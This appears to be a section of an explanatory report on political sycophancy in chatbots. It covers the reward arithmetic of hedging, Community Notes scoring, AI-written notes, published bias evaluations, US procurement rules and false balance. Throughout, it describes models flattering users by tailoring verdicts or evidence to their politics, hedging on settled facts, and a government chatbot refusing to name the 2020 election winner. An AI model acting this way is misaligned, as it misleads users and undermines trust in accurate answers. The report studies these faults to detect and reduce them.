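Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a mixed answer 0, and a wrong verdict loses *w* points. A model whose verdict has probability *p* of being right expects to earn *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), so it should commit itself whenever:

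p > w / (1 + w)

If the penalty for a wrong verdict is 1 point, the model should give a verdict whenever it is more than 50% sure, but if the penalty is 3 points, it should hedge unless it is more than 75% sure.

Training on users' ratings can teach a model to hedge. If partisans prefer a mixed answer to an unwelcome verdict 70% of the time, their ratings give the mixed answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more reward. When the model can tell which side the user is on, training will favour hedging unless a correct but unwelcome verdict receives at least that much extra reward for accuracy.

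Finding enough claims with reliable answers is difficult. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, as Renault and colleagues found, so a reward based on one fact-checker's verdicts would reflect that person's mistakes and judgement calls. Developers also couldn't be sure that a habit learned on old, settled claims would carry over to current news.

A second option is to hide the user's politics from whoever grades the answer. If graders see only the claim and the verdict, they can't reward a model for telling Democrats one thing and Republicans another. This is possible with hired raters or AI judges, but not with thumbs-down ratings from users, who know their own politics. Hiding the user's politics also wouldn't remove the deference that models learn before preference training.

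Developers could also hide the user's politics from the model. Fu and colleagues mention a proposal called self-blinding, in which a model considers the question without the details that might bias it. That should help if the model is responding to the user's identity, but less so if it defers to any claim it reads, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out a way to distinguish these two causes, by attributing the same false statement to different sources and varying whether the user will see the answer.

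Giving the chatbot a centrist persona looks less promising. Fu and colleagues assigned left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas to five models. The personas changed the models' starting positions considerably but had little effect on how far those positions then shifted in response to users' identities and opinions.

A third option is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each party. Simulations by Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues suggest that this deals with a shared slant better than with flattery. The average can also still be distorted, because an answer that one side loves and the other dislikes can score well.

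### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes scores notes in a way that avoids the partisan bias a simple vote would risk. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that on Birdwatch, the pilot version, users' partisanship predicted their judgements far better than the content did. Users were more likely to write negative evaluations of tweets from the other party, and to rate the other party's evaluations as unhelpful. The researchers add that this doesn't necessarily make the system bad at finding misleading posts.

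Community Notes now predicts each rating from several quantities, which it estimates from the whole history of ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Raters don't state their politics, so the system infers a leaning from whom they tend to agree with. In practice, this leaning closely matches the left-right divide. If a note is popular only with one side, the last term accounts for its popularity. The helpfulness score measures the remaining appeal, and X shows a note publicly once this score passes a threshold.

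Suppose raters on the left have a leaning of −1 and raters on the right +1, and ignore the first two terms. Note A averages 1.0 from the left and 0.2 from the right, so its helpfulness score is 0.6 and its leaning is −0.4. Note B averages 0.7 from each side, so its helpfulness score is 0.7 and its leaning is 0. If 80% of raters are on the left, A has the higher simple average (0.84 to 0.70), but B has the higher helpfulness score.

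Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether AI could write notes that succeed under these rules. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system searched for evidence and posted 1,614 notes on X, all labelled as AI-written. They compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

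| Raters | Advantage of AI notes over human notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +0.095 |
| Neutral | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better than human notes across the political spectrum, but on these estimates the advantage is close to zero among raters on the right. Their main model, which uses each rater's exact leaning, implies that the advantage reaches zero at a leaning of about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. Raters with more extreme leanings may prefer the human notes.

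X showed 13.1% of the AI notes publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes therefore tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Raters' tags suggest they found the AI notes more neutrally worded and better sourced.

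This is good evidence that an AI can write corrections that people with different politics find helpful. But the raters were volunteers judging notes on other people's posts, and Li and Bakker didn't measure whether anyone who believed a post changed their mind. The system also skipped posts when it found too little evidence, so the result may not extend to claims that are harder to settle.

Agreement across parties doesn't prove that a verdict is accurate. Both sides can share a mistake, and an accurate Community Note on X may never appear if one side hates it. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), human contributors' ratings still determine which notes the public sees, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A developer could use a similar score for cross-party agreement to train a chatbot, but would need to check accuracy separately,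 since a vague answer that offends nobody might also score well.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

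- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate sides
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Charged liberal questions skewed answers more than charged conservative ones.

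OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it doesn't give the rate for political questions. The evaluation left out web search, which chatbots need in order to check recent claims.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic warns that differences in set-up may have affected the comparison. For example, Claude had its usual instructions, which ask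 for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

GPT-5's judgements of even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, which may ease suspicion about a company grading its rivals with its own model. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

Neither test measures whether verdicts are accurate. A chatbot that wrote equally good defences of a false Democratic claim and a false Republican one could do well on Anthropic's main score. Both companies try to protect facts in their guidelines. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The first fault OpenAI lists doesn't include factual disagreement, so a chatbot can tell users they are wrong without losing marks for it.

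OpenAI tests for sycophancy separately. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% of replies to prompts designed to provoke them. It acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower users' satisfaction. Both companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are more useful as examples of how to test than as a guide to current chatbots.

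### The government as a customer

The US government has also pressed companies to show that their models are neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

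Under that exception, a sycophantic chatbot could arguably satisfy the neutrality principle while giving a conservative slant to someone who had said they were conservative. It would still violate the first principle if it got a fact wrong.

The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies can ask sellers for the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made a clause on the principles mandatory for most of its AI purchases and listed prompt pairs among the independent tests that sellers must support. Lawfare criticises the OMB guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves.

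The opposite worry is that the government will do the evaluating. In August 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC and three other groups objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government (EPIC, 2026). They argued that undefined neutrality rules could make models less accurate and let an administration punish answers it disliked.

The GSA's final clause for new AI contracts took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy first. But the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

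The new wording is better suited to keeping verdicts accurate because a company can check a factual answer more easily than it can prove ideological neutrality. The risk is that the customer also has political preferences. For example, the administration's own America.gov chatbot refused to tell some users who won the 2020 election.

### When balance misleads

The main objection to these methods is that a model trained to seem neutral may start hedging on settled facts. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this false balance, presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. One of its examples is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but said it was fine for others to keep questioning it.

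A chatbot could treat the claim about insurance premiums the same way, telling everyone that "experts disagree". Democrats could then keep believing the claim while Republicans kept doubting it. The answer would be sycophantic toward both sides, but a test that only compared answers to Democrats and Republicans would not detect this. Users might not complain either, since they rated neutral answers to questions about values highly.

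The usual reply is that a chatbot can change its tone and the evidence it presents while keeping its verdict fixed. OpenAI's evaluation allows a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its facts and reasoning stay neutral. The company says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that ChatGPT's tone settings "don't change the facts".

Some models can keep their verdicts accurate when users doubt them. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of the three models it tested retreated into false balance when users expressed scepticism about established science. Llama asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as strongly, as measured by its wording (from 0.066 to 0.185). Qwen also asserted it more often, but in softer language, so its tone changed more than its position.

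This result is encouraging but only partly answers the objection. The experiment put models under pressure from sceptical users, but it doesn't show what happens after a company trains a model to seem neutral. Scientific consensus may also be easier to defend than a verdict on a politician's claim.

Changing a chatbot's tone may not make users accept an unwelcome verdict or forgive the chatbot for it. In the experiments on agreement, there was little sign that warmth or flattery made criticism easier to accept, though validation made conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot might therefore keep users happier by acknowledging why a claim seemed plausible before rejecting it, but none of these experiments tested that on a factual verdict.

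Choosing evidence with the user in mind has better support, because citing a friendly source did help in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. But a chatbot that picks sources to suit each user can also pick facts to suit them, and so mislead people without saying anything false. A developer who allows this tailoring should check the evidence each user sees as well as the verdict. For example, the developer could show someone only the evidence, ask what verdict it supports, and see whether the answer is the same for the versions given to Democrats and Republicans.
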